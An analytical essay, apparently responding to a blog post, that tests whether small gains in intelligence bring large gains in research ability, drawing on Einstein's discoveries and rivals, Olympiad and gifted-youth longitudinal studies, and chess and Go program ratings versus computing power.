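At first, hardly anyone accepted Einstein's idea of light quanta. Towards Keeperhood's *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* takes its account of the reaction from Hofstadter's *Surfaces and Essences*. Robert Millikan confirmed Einstein's prediction for the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, but insisted that light quanta had no theoretical basis. The Nobel committee gave Einstein the 1921 prize for the law of the photoelectric effect and did not mention light quanta. Most doubts ended only in 1923, when Arthur Compton found that X-rays bounce off electrons as particles would.

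Towards Keeperhood sees physicists' long rejection of light quanta as a sign of how far ahead Einstein was. That is reasonable, but physicists gain little time from an idea they don't use. Without Einstein, Compton's results would probably have pushed them towards light quanta in the 1920s. Einstein's idea did have some effect before then, by giving Millikan an equation to test. In 1924 Einstein extended the combination of wave and particle behaviour to matter, which strongly influenced Erwin Schrödinger, a founder of quantum mechanics. Einstein probably saved physicists several years, and at most about two decades.

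### Brownian motion

Tiny particles suspended in water jiggle constantly. The botanist Robert Brown studied this motion in 1827, and by the 1860s some scientists suspected that water molecules were hitting the particles and moving them. Critics replied that a molecule is far too light to move anything visible. The dispute mattered because several prominent scientists still doubted that atoms existed.

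Einstein's treatment in 1905 rests on a formula for how quickly such particles spread out:

D = RT / (6πηaN)

Here D is the rate of spreading, R the gas constant, T the temperature, η the liquid's viscosity, a the radius of a particle and N Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of any substance. To derive the formula, Einstein imagined a steady force pushing the particles to one side. Friction limits how fast they drift, while their random motion spreads them back. When the two flows cancel, D must have the value above. Experimenters can measure everything in the formula except N, so they can use it to count molecules.

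William Sutherland, a physicist in Melbourne, derived the formula in Einstein's paper on Brownian motion before Einstein did. According to Duplantier's *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (2007), Sutherland presented the result at a congress in New Zealand in January 1904 and submitted a fuller version to the *Philosophical Magazine* in March 1905, two months before Einstein submitted his paper. Sutherland's work may have received less attention because a misprint removed Avogadro's number from the first published version, the title of the second referred to the mass of albumin, a protein, and most theoretical physicists in this area worked in German. Sutherland may even have influenced Einstein, who was discussing Sutherland's work with his friend Michele Besso in 1903.

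Einstein went further by calculating how far a particle strays from its starting point. The distance grows with the square root of time, so a particle typically strays twice as far in four times as long. Jean Perrin's experiments of 1908 and 1909 confirmed the theory and convinced most of those who still doubted that atoms existed. But according to *100 years of Einstein's theory of Brownian motion*, the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski had worked out a similar theory well before Einstein and had not published it because he wanted to test it first. He published in 1906, after seeing Einstein's paper, so without Einstein physics would have had the theory perhaps a year later.

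### Special relativity

By 1905 experimenters had repeatedly failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had found equations, now called the Lorentz transformations, that relate the positions and times measured by observers in relative motion. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré put them in their correct form. *Poincaré and Special Relativity* (2011) lists other ideas Poincaré had before Einstein's 1905 paper appeared, including the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, the rule for combining velocities, and the method Einstein used to synchronise distant clocks.

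Einstein seems to have worked independently. *Convergences and Divergences* (2025) reviews the case made by the historian Gerald Holton, who found no documentary evidence that Einstein knew Poincaré's papers of 1904 and 1905. Holton also points out that Lorentz and Poincaré started from the transformations, while Einstein deduced them from two postulates, the relativity principle and the constant speed of light. Einstein could then do without the ether, which the other two kept. *Poincaré and Special Relativity* concludes that Poincaré understood both the principle and the transformations less fully than Einstein did.

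*Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (Giacomini, 2025) gives Einstein less credit and treats special relativity as the result of a wider change already under way in physics. Either way, the equations did not depend on Einstein, though without him physicists might have needed a few more years to see that the equations describe space and time themselves.

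### General relativity

Newton's theory of gravity conflicts with special relativity because in it gravity acts instantly at any distance. Einstein started on this problem in 1907. His main clue was that a person in free fall feels no weight, which suggested that gravity and acceleration are closely related. By 1912 he needed a geometry that could describe this, but he had skipped most of his mathematics lectures as a student. He asked his old classmate Marcel Grossmann, by then a professor of mathematics, who came back the next day and told him to use Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces. Weinstein (2023) describes their collaboration in *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?*

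Einstein's notebook from the following winter contains equations very close to the final ones. Straumann (2011) says in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* that Einstein missed the final theory by "a hair's breadth". Einstein rejected these equations because he could not reconcile them with other conditions he thought the theory had to meet, such as agreement with Newton's law where gravity is weak. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a different theory, the *Entwurf* ("draft") theory. Einstein and Besso used it to calculate the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit. Newton's theory left about 45 arcseconds per century of this rotation unexplained, and the *Entwurf* theory gave 18. Einstein kept the theory for two more years.

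Einstein abandoned his 1913 theory of gravity in the autumn of 1915 and went back to equations like those in his notebook. On November 18 he announced that his new theory gave the right figure for the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. The mathematician David Hilbert congratulated him and joked about how quickly he could calculate. Einstein was quick because he was reusing the method he and Besso had worked out in 1913, although his paper did not mention Besso. He presented the final equations on November 25.

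Hilbert had presented his own version five days earlier. But Sauer (1998), in *The Relativity of Discovery*, reports that the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, stamped December 6, do not yet contain the explicit equations. This rules out the suspicion that Einstein took the last step from Hilbert. Einstein had more influence on Hilbert than the reverse, since Hilbert was building on Einstein's framework and rewrote his paper before it came out in March 1916. If Einstein had fallen ill in November 1915, Hilbert might well have finished the theory within months.

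Giulini and Straumann think that if Einstein had left physics in 1912, other physicists would still have found general relativity, but "much later". In their view, these physicists would have started by treating gravity as an ordinary field in flat space, then found that the only consistent version leads to Einstein's equations. Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli took a first step toward this in 1939, and others developed the approach from the 1950s. The physicist Hans Ohanian, whom Pitts (2017) quotes in *Progress and Gravity*, puts the delay at "some twenty years".

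Einstein thought it "practically impossible for anybody to hit on the gravitational equations" without his principle of general relativity. In *Einstein's Equations for Spin 2 Mass 0 from Noether's Converse Hilbertian Assertion* (2016), Pitts argues that particle physicists could have found the equations much earlier than they did by using mathematics related to Emmy Noether's theorems of 1918. Einstein and Pitts both already knew the equations when they made these judgments, which makes any route to them look easier to find or to rule out.

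Physicists already had a respectable alternative, which is one reason to expect a long delay. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a simpler theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity, and Pitts argues that it was the more reasonable choice until the evidence from Mercury came in. Even then, unseen matter near the Sun could have explained the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Nordström's theory failed in 1919, when astronomers found that the Sun bends starlight, but they were looking for this effect because Einstein had predicted it. Without him, Nordström's theory might have lasted many years. A delay of 20 to 40 years seems plausible.

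### Mistakes and speed

Towards Keeperhood's claim that Einstein could reason through very complex thought experiments "without making a mistake" is false. Einstein held the mistaken *Entwurf* theory for more than two years and defended it partly with a bad argument. He claimed that any theory like Nordström's would violate conservation of energy, but Giulini and Straumann show that he had probably left out part of the energy.

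His 1905 doctoral thesis also contained an error in a formula for how much suspended particles thicken a liquid. One of Perrin's students measured the effect and found it almost four times as large as Einstein had predicted. Einstein rechecked his calculation and found nothing wrong. He asked his collaborator Ludwig Hopf to check it, and Hopf found a mistake that had made the prediction too small by a factor of 2.5.

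In 1911 Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of starlight, and in 1913 he urged astronomers to measure it during the 1914 eclipse. The First World War prevented the measurement. If it had gone ahead, it would have contradicted his prediction, and he would have had to correct his theory to fit the result.

Ohanian even credits Einstein's lead of "ten or twenty years" to his mistakes, and counts the principle that gravity and acceleration are equivalent as one of them. Few physicists would call that principle a mistake, but Einstein clearly did make errors on the way to his success. He followed ideas for years and changed course when they failed, sometimes with help.

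The post also says that Einstein made key discoveries "much faster than the whole remaining field of theoretical physics combined". This is probably true of general relativity and perhaps of light quanta, but it is doubtful for special relativity and false for Brownian motion, where Sutherland and Smoluchowski were at least level with him. Even for general relativity, "the whole remaining field" is misleading, because only a handful of physicists were working on a new theory of gravity. Einstein outpaced them, but nobody knows whether he would have outpaced a hundred physicists working on the same problem.

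Other theorists together discovered at least as much as Einstein did. Niels Bohr published his model of the atom in 1913, and a mostly younger group created quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926. Still, Giulini and Straumann write that a sizable fraction of 20th-century physics is Einstein's work and that most of the rest is connected to it in some way, which is true of no one else in the period.

### Credit and time saved

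Near-ties like those of 1905 are common. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton thought that many other discoveries appeared to be the work of one person only because others pursuing them stopped when they saw that someone had succeeded.

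Usually one person gets nearly all the credit for such a discovery. Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper *The Economics of Superstars* explains a similar pattern in economics, where a slightly better singer can earn many times as much as a rival. Listeners do not accept several mediocre concerts in place of one excellent one, and a recording lets the best singer reach everyone at little extra cost. The pattern is more extreme in science, because anyone can use a theory once it is in print, and discovering it again is worth almost nothing.

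Suppose two physicists work on the same twenty problems, each of which takes the slower one ten years. The other is 5% faster and finishes each problem six months earlier. The faster physicist gets credit for all twenty discoveries, although the world gets each one only six months sooner. Luck would make the result less lopsided. If chance typically shifted each finishing time by a year, the faster physicist would finish first on about thirteen of the twenty problems.

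The counterfactual gain from a discovery is how much sooner the world gets it, which can differ greatly from the credit the discoverer receives. Duplantier gives citation counts from 2004 for Einstein's early papers, which can be compared with the estimates above.

| Paper | Citations by 2004 | Likely wait without Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral thesis, with the diffusion formula | 1,447 | Little or none for the formula |
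| Brownian motion | 1,368 | About a year |
| Special relativity | 664 | A few years |
| Light quanta | 325 | Several years, at most about two decades |

If citations measured time saved, the order would be reversed. Citations partly reflect how useful a formula is to chemists and engineers, and researchers rarely cite a paper for ideas that have become textbook knowledge. Still, the table shows that citation counts can be badly misleading about what a scientist contributed. Sutherland's case also shows that credit does not always go to the person who finished first.

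Counterfactual gain depends both on a researcher's ability and on how many other capable people are working on the same problem. A physicist with a small advantage might bring a discovery forward by six months in a crowded field, but by twenty years in one with few rivals. Einstein's long lead in gravity therefore reflects both his ability and the small number of people competing with him.

### What set Einstein apart

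General relativity is the strongest evidence that small gains in intelligence bring large gains in research ability. Einstein supplied the central idea, worked on it for eight years and reached a theory that others might not have found for decades. Grossmann and Besso helped, but Weinstein concludes that the framework was mainly Einstein's own.

The range of Einstein's work is also evidence that he had some lasting advantage over other good physicists. Merton thought genius mattered even though several people often make the same discovery independently. In his view, a genius makes many discoveries that would otherwise have taken many different people. Lord Kelvin, for example, took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries. Sutherland came close to Einstein on diffusion and Poincaré on special relativity, but neither of them did both, let alone light quanta and general relativity. Suppose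 a good physicist had a one-in-ten chance of making each of Einstein's four main discoveries. Even among a thousand such physicists, there would be only about a 10% chance that anyone made all four by luck.

The argument for steep returns works only if Einstein's advantage was small and was an advantage in intelligence. In his 2008 essay *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky suspected that most brilliant people who achieve little do so because they fail to choose an important problem, find a new way to approach it, or keep at it for years, rather than because they lack brilliance. A commenter replied that Einstein may have managed all these things because he was more intelligent. That is possible, but if intelligence includes judgment about problems, Einstein's lead in it may not have been small.

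Einstein's physical intuition probably mattered a lot. Hilbert was a much stronger mathematician, but he joined the search for a theory of gravity late and relied on Einstein's physical ideas. A commenter under Towards Keeperhood's post says that von Neumann envied Einstein's intuition for physics and that Einstein lacked von Neumann's mathematical skill. This looks more like a difference in kinds of talent than a small lead for Einstein on a single scale.

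Einstein's independence both helped and hindered him. He taught himself much of his physics and was willing to take light quanta seriously when established physicists were not. But he spent years on the foundations of statistical mechanics without knowing that the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs was doing much the same work, and he depended on Grossmann for mathematics he had not learned.

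Einstein benefited from good timing in 1905. Others came very close to two of his results that year, which suggests that the problems were ready for someone to solve. Timing explains less of his success with general relativity, because astronomers had known of Mercury's odd motion since 1859 and few people in 1907 thought that physics needed a new theory of gravity.

### The search for a unified field theory

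Einstein's later career is a rough test of whether the same mind keeps producing major work. From the 1920s until his death in 1955, he tried to unite gravity and electromagnetism in one theory. He failed, although he had fame and assistants and no longer worked at the patent office. Pitts calls these years "barren decades", and Giulini and Straumann date all his major lasting contributions to the first quarter of the twentieth century.

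Age may explain part of the decline, but Einstein could still think well about physics. In 1935 he and two colleagues published an argument about quantum mechanics that drew attention to entanglement, now a central subject in the field.

A change of method may have hurt Einstein's later work. Pitts describes research by the historian Jürgen Renn and others showing that Einstein found general relativity by combining mathematics with physical checks, such as agreement with Newton's law and conservation of energy. Einstein later gave most of the credit to mathematical principles, partly to defend his search for a unified theory. If he believed this account, he was relying on only the mathematical half of the method that had led him to general relativity.

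The problem was also probably impossible to solve at the time. Physicists were only beginning to understand the two nuclear forces, and Einstein's theories left them out. A small advantage over his colleagues could not have made up for that.

Einstein's later decades are consistent with the view that small gains in intelligence bring large gains in research ability. A slight advantage in intelligence leads to many discoveries only while there are many problems that are just too hard for everyone else, and Einstein had several of these in 1905. For a similar advantage to set off a cascade of discoveries, each discovery would have to make more problems solvable, and for Einstein that stopped after about twenty years.

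## Young mathematicians followed through their careers

Researchers can study how much output rises with ability by testing gifted teenagers and counting what they achieve as adults. Einstein's career cannot show this because nobody measured his intelligence. Two large projects have followed young people in this way, one with contestants in an international mathematics competition and the other with American children in the top 1% of ability.

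### Olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students. Each country may enter up to six students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. For *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) searched for records of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. They used a volunteer-run database of mathematicians to find doctorates, and an American Mathematical Society database to find publications and citations up to 2015. They also checked who had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, or spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which invites only leading researchers.

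Higher scorers did better on every measure. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point went with about 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Compounded over 22 points, or about two standard deviations of the contestants' scores, that comes to roughly 1.8 times the publications and 2.6 times the citations.

Both multiples reflect career choice as well as research ability. Only 22% of the contestants took a doctorate in mathematics, and each extra point raised the chance of taking one by about one percentage point. Someone who scored 27 was therefore about three times as likely to take a doctorate as someone who scored 5. The multiples are also approximate. Zero has no logarithm, so Agarwal and Gaule added one to every count before taking logarithms, which makes going from no papers to one count as a doubling. Since the share with doctorates triples over those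 22 points, the average number of papers probably rises by a factor of more than 1.8.

Career choice can't be the whole explanation, because high scorers also did better than others in the same career. Agarwal and Gaule compared three groups with doctorates in mathematics: 145 gold medallists, 520 silver and bronze medallists, and about 9,000 graduates of ten leading doctoral programmes. The gold medallists did best in publications, citations, congress invitations and Fields Medals.

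The argument about Einstein depends on returns being steep near the top, and a cascade would be easier to believe if they also grew steeper there. Agarwal and Gaule fitted straight lines to their data and did not test for an upward bend. For publications and citations, the lines are on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line already means that each extra point multiplies output by the same amount. In their online appendix, they let the slope differ above and below the medal cut-offs. The differences were small and not statistically significant, but the estimates around the gold cut-off are too imprecise to rule out a bend there.

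One result hints that research output rises faster with ability at the top. A point on the two hardest problems, where mostly the strongest contestants score, predicted nearly twice as large a gain in publications and citations as a point on the other four. But a point on a hard problem may also take more ability to earn, and because of the scale problem the data cannot separate these two explanations.

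### Why rare prizes show larger differences

In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) looked at who won 126 major scientific awards, including the Nobel Prizes, between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 gold medallists from the Mathematical Olympiad had won at least one, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists. The gold medallists' rate was about 75 times that of former undergraduates of ten of the world's leading universities. The 2020 study found that gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading programmes.

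These ratios are far larger than the differences in publications because prizes go only to people whose careers pass a very high threshold, and a small lead in a group's average greatly increases how many of its members pass it. Suppose lifetime achievement follows a bell curve in each of two groups, and the second group's average is half an SD higher than the first's.

| Height of the bar, in SDs above the first group's average | Share of first group above it | Share of second group above it | Ratio |
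|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 7.3 |

The difference between the groups is the same in every row. By the same arithmetic, an average lead of about 1.4 SDs is enough to produce the 75-fold ratio between gold medallists and university alumni. So a ratio of 50 or 75 does not mean the typical gold medallist discovers that many times as much. The Fields Medal also has an age limit of 40, which favours people who started early, and prizes concentrate credit on whoever finishes first. But if a few breakthroughs account for most scientific progress, prizes may be a better measure of output than the number of papers.

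The IQ gap between gold and silver medallists is hard to determine, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that contestants are the most talented one in 30,000 people, that talent follows a bell curve, and that the Olympiad ranks them perfectly. Gold medallists, about the top 8% of contestants, would then be about a third of an SD, or five IQ points, ahead of silver medallists, the next 16%. Those five points would bring 2.6 times as many major prizes, which is a large increase but well short of tenfold.

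The true gap could be larger or smaller. Some countries' teams are much easier to get into than others, which widens the spread of talent among contestants. Luck has the opposite effect, because some people who would usually win silver win gold on a good day.

Returns also seem to differ between sciences. Agarwal and colleagues counted 107 awards won by former contestants in five science Olympiads, and mathematics contestants had won 82% of them. Chemistry contestants had won one and biology contestants none. One possible explanation is that chemists and biologists depend more on equipment and luck. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this because mathematics contestants also won 11 awards in other fields, though 11 awards are too few to rule it out. They suggest that mathematics contests may test more useful abilities or draw on more students. If equipment and luck do explain the difference, a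 gain in intelligence would speed up theoretical work much more than laboratory work.

### The top 1% at age 13

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971. The study is following 5,000 people over 50 years, according to Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007). Its researchers found most of them by giving the SAT, an American college entrance exam for students of about 17, to children under 13. Ordinary school tests can't distinguish able children from exceptionally able ones, because both get nearly everything right. On the SAT, the scores of 12-year-olds in the top 1% are as spread out as those of typical college applicants. IQs in the top 1% run from about 137 to over 200, which is more than a third of the whole IQ range.

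Kell and Lubinski (2014), in *The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Maturity*, divided 2,329 participants into four equal groups by their scores. Everyone was in the top 1%, but the average score was 858 out of 1,600 in the bottom quarter and 1,231 in the top quarter. More than 25 years after the test, the two groups had done very differently:

| Outcome | Odds in the top quarter relative to the bottom quarter |
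|---|---|
| Doctorate | 3.6 |
| At least one patent | 3.0 |
| At least one scientific or literary publication | 4.5 to 5 for each type |
| Income in the top 5% | 2.3 |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so these figures overstate how many times more likely success was. About 13% of the top quarter held a patent, 2.75 times the share in the bottom quarter (about 5%). The exaggeration is greater for more common outcomes, such as doctorates. But the figures also understate differences in output, because someone with twenty patents counts the same as someone with one.

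Kell and Lubinski also describe 320 participants who scored in the top one in 10,000. By the age of 38, 44% of them had a doctorate, compared with 23% of participants in the top 1% and 2% of Americans. This group is a hundred times as rare as the top 1%, but only about twice as likely to have a doctorate. However, doctorates are a poor test of whether small gains in intelligence bring large gains in research ability, because the share of people with one can't exceed 100% and many people with doctorates discover little.

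The researchers mainly wanted to test the "threshold hypothesis", the idea that beyond some level extra ability no longer matters. This is nearly the opposite of the threshold effect in the argument about Einstein. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010) calls the idea inaccurate because differences within the top 1% predict achievement decades later. In *Intellectual Precocity* (2021), Lubinski and Benbow explain that earlier studies seemed to find a plateau because they had too few people, stopped too early or used tests and measures of success that could not pick up exceptional results. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviewed a wider set of studies and also found little consistent evidence of a plateau.

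The returns don't flatten, which gives some support to the claim about Einstein but doesn't mean that they steepen. A graph that spaced the four quarters evenly would curve upward even if success rose steadily with the score, because the quarters' average scores rise by 108 points, then 90, then 175.

In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), Park, Lubinski and Benbow tested whether higher scorers achieved more only because they had received more education. They compared participants whose highest degrees were at the same level. Among holders of bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees alike, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow add that similar results hold after adjusting for the quality of the university.

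Still, test scores are a poor guide to what any one person will achieve. According to Wai and Brown, the correlation between cognitive ability and creative achievement in the general population is about 0.2, so ability accounts for about 4% of the variation in achievement. Much of that research relies on self-reported achievements and leaves out gifted students, so the true relationship at the top may be stronger. But people of similar ability still differ widely in what they achieve. Of the 320 participants in the top one in 10,000, 49 held patents. The typical holder had three, and one had 19.

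### How small advantages multiply

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, tried to explain such differences in the same 1957 paper that reported tenfold gaps in productivity between researchers. He suggested that publishing a paper takes about eight separate abilities: finding a good problem, making progress on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, writing it up, learning from criticism, submitting the paper and persisting with revisions. If output is proportional to the product of all eight, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each will produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

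This model also produces a heavy tail. Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Output therefore tends towards a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. Suppose that a person one SD above average on any single factor is 30% better at it, and that the factors are independent. A person one SD above average on the combined scale then produces about twice as much as the typical researcher, and a person three SDs above produces about nine times as much, though neither has an exceptional talent for any one factor.

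In Shockley's model, the effect of a small gain in intelligence depends on how many factors it improves. If it improves all eight by 10%, a researcher's output slightly more than doubles. If it improves only the ability to solve problems by 10%, output rises by 10%. Some factors may also have a natural limit. A researcher who already recognises 80% of worthwhile results can raise output by at most 25% through perfect judgment.

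An AI that improves only at solving problems others have chosen might therefore gain much less research ability than one would expect from its test scores. If it also became better at choosing problems, judging results and persisting, the gains would multiply.

The Olympiad mainly tests one of these factors, problem-solving. Contestants have a few hours to solve problems they know have solutions, whereas mathematicians choose their own questions and spend years on ones that may have no solution. The Olympiad results may therefore underestimate the gain from improving every ability at once. They could also overestimate the gain from improving problem-solving alone, because contestants who are good at it may also have other strengths.

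The precocious youth study shows that even mental ability has several parts. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 participants who took spatial ability tests as well as the SAT. Their mathematics and verbal SAT scores explained 10.5% of the variation in what kind of creative work they later did, such as patents or publications in the humanities, and spatial ability explained another 7.5%. Someone who chose future inventors by SAT scores alone would miss many of the best candidates.

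### Training, motivation, country and luck

Practice can raise a contestant's score without improving their research ability much. That would weaken the link between scores and later output, so the true returns to ability could be steeper than the measured ones. But good teachers may help a student both win medals and become a mathematician, which would make the returns to ability look steeper than they are. Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of a contestant's talent is innate. Training is less of a problem in the precocious youth study. A participant recalls in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2015), a blog post about the study, that children in the 1970s took the SAT "cold", without years of practice tests.

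Motivation is harder to rule out. Teenagers who love mathematics practise more for the Olympiad and are more likely to spend their lives on the subject, so part of the apparent effect of ability may be an effect of interest. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (2006), Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 as children with 586 graduate students from top American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties the two groups were about equally successful. A very high childhood test score therefore predicted success about as well as admission to a leading programme, even though the graduate students had already proved their commitment through years of study. Many of those students had presumably scored lower as children, so their results also suggest that commitment can make up for some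 difference in ability.

Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They estimate that coming from a low-income country reduces later output by about as much as scoring 12 points lower, which is more than half of the 22-point difference in the earlier example. Opportunity can therefore matter as much as a large difference in ability, even among some of the world's most talented teenagers. Differences between countries cannot explain the link between scores and output, however, since the link also holds among people from the same country.

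Luck affects Olympiad scores as well as careers. If chance accounted for half of the variation in scores, the true effect of ability would be about twice as strong as the measured one. A real advantage equivalent to 22 points would then be associated with about 3.2 times as many publications, instead of 1.8 times.

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra et al., 2016) found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence of their papers. In the paper's model, the impact of each paper is the product of a factor that stays constant throughout the scientist's career and a random factor that varies between papers. Ability matters in this model, but the people with the most extraordinary records will usually have been lucky too. If that applies to Einstein, his discoveries make his lead in ability look larger than it was. This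 fits the claim that he was only slightly ahead, but it also means that ability explains less of what he achieved.

Early luck can also lead to later success. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won or missed a grant. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding as the others. An Olympiad medal might help a career in the same way, so Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants just above and just below each medal cut-off. The better medal had no clear effect on later careers, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest one. The gap between gold and silver medallists therefore probably comes more from the abilities behind their scores than from the medals.

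### Where the tests run out

Both projects include some of the best mathematicians of their generation. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, won an Olympiad gold medal in 1982. Terence Tao, who won a Fields Medal in 2006, was in both. But the tests cannot show how far ahead such people are of other top scorers. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, 2007) studied 18 participants who later held scientific or technical posts at America's top 50 universities. As children, they averaged 697 out of 800 on the mathematics section. Two of them had perfect scores, and a harder test might have shown a large difference between those two or none.

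A sample of a few thousand contestants also contains very few people near Einstein's level. Fewer than ten of the 4,710 won a Fields Medal, far too few to tell a steady rise from one that steepens at the very top. A test's ceiling could also make a steady rise appear to steepen. If people of widely differing ability all scored the maximum of 42, the most able of them would raise the group's average output, and the last few points would seem to bring an unusually large gain.

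## Chess and Go programs passing the human champions

Chess and Go programs started as weak as human beginners and became far stronger than any human. Records of their ratings and computing power go back decades. If small gains bring unusually large results near the top of the human range, progress should have sped up as the programs approached the champions' level.

### Ratings and matches

Elo ratings measure playing strength in both games. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

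E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%.

A small lead in skill becomes a much larger advantage over a match. Ignoring draws, a player with a 64% chance of winning each game has an 83% chance of winning an 11-game match, and would almost never lose a 101-game match. We therefore can't tell much from a title, or from credit for a discovery, about how far ahead the winner was. The two highest peak ratings among human players are Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 and Garry Kasparov's 2,851. At those ratings, Carlsen's expected score against Kasparov would be only 54%.

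The Elo scale is logarithmic. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in playing strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its strength by the same factor every year. Whether that growth counts as steady or explosive depends on which scale one prefers, but a sudden bend at the champions' level would show up on either.

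### Decades to reach the champions

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with Alex Bernstein's program of 1957, the first that could play a complete game. Its rating was about 800, a beginner's level, although that figure comes from a chart with no stated source. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not prove that it deserved a higher rating than his. In 2006 Rybka reached 2,902, above any human before or since. The climb took 49 years, an average of 43 points a year.

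Much of that time was spent closing the gap between novices and trained players, which comes mostly from training. The upper part of the range is a better comparison for Einstein and his rivals. At 43 points a year, a program takes 16 years to go from professional level, about 2,200, to Carlsen's record, but less than nine months to go from Kasparov's best rating to Carlsen's.

The programs' ratings rose steadily, but a steady rise in rating produces a sudden reversal in match results. A program's chance of winning an 11-game match against the champion goes from 17% when it is rated 100 points below the champion to 83% when it is rated 100 points above. At the average rate of improvement, a program gains those 200 points in less than five years.

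Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from human beginner to champion level, according to Grace (2020) in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Programs were better than human beginners by 1987, though the early data are poor because few programs entered tournaments. In May 2017 AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Grace estimates that programs for English draughts took about 38 years to go from beginner to superhuman play.

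### After the champions

Chess programs kept improving at almost the same rate after they passed the best humans. Between 2006 and July 2020, the top rating on the Swedish list that AI Impacts used rose from 2,902 to 3,558, or 47 points a year, compared with 43 before 2006.

Progress has continued since then. Version 18 of Stockfish, a free chess program, gained up to 46 points over version 17, which came out in 2024. Version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 more, according to Stockfish's release notes. Together, these gains average roughly 45 points a year, but they are not directly comparable with the older figures because the developers measured them under their own test conditions.

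Current ratings are hard to interpret. In May, CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that tests chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in fast games. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting position, and at 3,829 in another variant. The Stockfish team considers it almost impossible to rate the program on the human scale, because a human would have to play it long enough to get at least a few draws and wins.

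Draws also hide differences between the best programs. If one program beats another 19 times, loses twice and draws 79 games, the formula gives it a lead of only 60 points. But it won 90% of the games that weren't drawn, which corresponds to a lead of about 390 points. *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's measurements, gives a real example. In games with about a minute per player, version 17 was 72 points ahead of version 14 from ordinary openings, but 164 points ahead from openings chosen to favour one side.

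The project therefore also measures how much more thinking time the older version needs to play as well as the newer one. Version 14 needed about six times as long as version 17 in ten-second games, and about 16 times as long in one-minute games. These figures do not depend on the rating scale, and they suggest that three releases brought a large improvement, even if the gain in rating points looks small.

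### Rating points per doubling of computing power

Research on computing power relates two separately measured quantities, which the argument about Einstein does not do. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared programs from several decades and found that ten times the computing power went with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go. This is about 73 points per doubling, or about four times the playing strength for ten times the computing power.

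Thompson and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of faster computers from that of better programs, because both improved over the same decades. But better programs clearly mattered a great deal. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while Stockfish 8, from 2016, needs only about 100,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level.

An experiment with a single program avoids this problem. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a LessWrong post, describes matches in which Stockfish 8 played against itself with half the thinking time, then halved the time again and again. Grouping the results by threes gives these averages:

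| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 1,903 to 2,716 | 271 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 2,716 to 3,030 | 105 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 3,030 to 3,240 | 70 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3,240 to 3,302 | 21 |

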